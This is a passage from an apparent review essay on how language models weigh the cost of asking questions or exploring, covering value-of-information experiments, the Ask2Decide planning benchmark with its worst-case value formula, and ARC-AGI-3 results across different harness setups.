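The gain of up to 1.36 points reported in the abstract comes from the middle row. It doesn't seem very stable, because the appendix has another set of results for the same model, tasks and price, in which the program leads the best alternative by only 0.26. The program lost at the two highest prices. With correct probabilities, it should never do worse on average than asking nothing, so the negative score suggests that Gemini-2.5-Flash overestimated how much the answers would help.

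When the price rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average number of questions GPT-4.1 asked barely changed on these two tasks, falling from 11.8 to 11.5 for animals and from 8.1 to 8.0 for diseases. It fell by more than 40% on the other two tasks, choosing a flight and shopping online.

These results show more about the program than about the model's own judgement, because the program weighed the cost of looking. Dong and colleagues also tested a version in which the model decided when to stop. With the cost set at 0.05, GPT-4.1 scored 2.89 in that version, compared with 9.07 when the program decided. But the published prompts for that version don't mention the cost, so the model couldn't take it into account.

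The program also looks only one question ahead, so it would stop too early in cases like the tiger problem, where a second sound is useful only because it may lead to a third.

### Asking about facts that change the plan

In *Value of Information*, the cost of looking is explicit and the possible answers are known in advance. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to office work. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request, some out-of-date records and a solver (a program that finds the best plan for a given set of facts). An operator knows what has changed today but reveals it only in reply to specific questions, so asking "Any other constraints?" gets no useful answer.

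The researchers gave each hidden fact a value:

value of a fact = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true).

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If the same plan is best in both cases, asking has zero value. In a sweet-blending task, for example, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but does not change the best recipe, so there is no need to ask about it. A change in the price of maltose does alter the recipe, and asking about it has a value of 0.093. Unlike Howard's formula, this formula uses the worst case and no probabilities, so a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one.

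Many of the useful facts are paired with one that sounds just as important but has zero value. In one task, vehicle 1 has to return by 10:00, which changes the best routes, and vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40, which doesn't. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about vehicle 1 first.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Useful facts asked about | Twins asked about |
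|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 39% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 36% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 36% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most failures came from missing information. The three models that regularly asked questions asked about useful facts only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than about twins. On 17 larger tasks, this difference nearly vanished. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 11.2 questions per task but asked about only 24% of the useful facts and 21% of the twins.

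The models had the means to do better, because an agent could use the solver before asking to test how the best plan would change if a vehicle had to return early. But the value of a fact can depend on other hidden facts. In the task with the two vehicles, a 25-minute limit on each ride changes nothing by itself but has a value of 0.141 once the other facts are known.

Ask2Decide does not penalize questions, but the operator sends at most 15 messages. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about half that many questions, even though it had been told that its first plan would count. It therefore asked too few questions as well as the wrong ones. A real colleague might give a helpful answer to "any other constraints?", which would make the task easier.

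In other ways, real people may be less helpful than simulated ones. In 79 sessions with human operators, 43% of the replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers therefore made their simulated operator behave more like the human ones before testing the four models. An agent that assumes answers will always be complete will overestimate the value of asking.

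### Learning a game's rules by playing it

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, as Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). An agent can't ask anyone questions, so it has to find out what each control does by using it. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), which introduced the test, the scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed, so an agent loses points for experiments that teach it nothing.

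Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup, as Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

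Differences in memory probably explain much of the gap between the setups. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two changes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's previous reasoning available, and the other condensed the history when it grew too long. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had passed the first. An agent that forgets what a button did has to press it again, so it can explore inefficiently even if it chose each experiment well.

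Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes a post in which ARC Prize said that GPT-6 Astra did better than people on 96% of the levels and built a precise symbolic model of each new game. These results are strong evidence that current models can explore efficiently. Marcus calls the system impressive but asks how robust this ability is outside such puzzles.

The test does little to measure whether models weigh costs. It counts every action equally, whether a harmless experiment or a step towards the goal, so an agent never has to decide whether a check that costs 4 is worth making to avoid a mistake that costs 20. Computing is a separate expense, and GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard setup cost $26,000. The agent also can't skip exploration and rely on what usually happens, because it starts without the rules. A version of the games in which some experiments cost ten times as much as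 others, with the costs shown in advance and changed between rounds, would test whether the same models explore less when exploring costs more.
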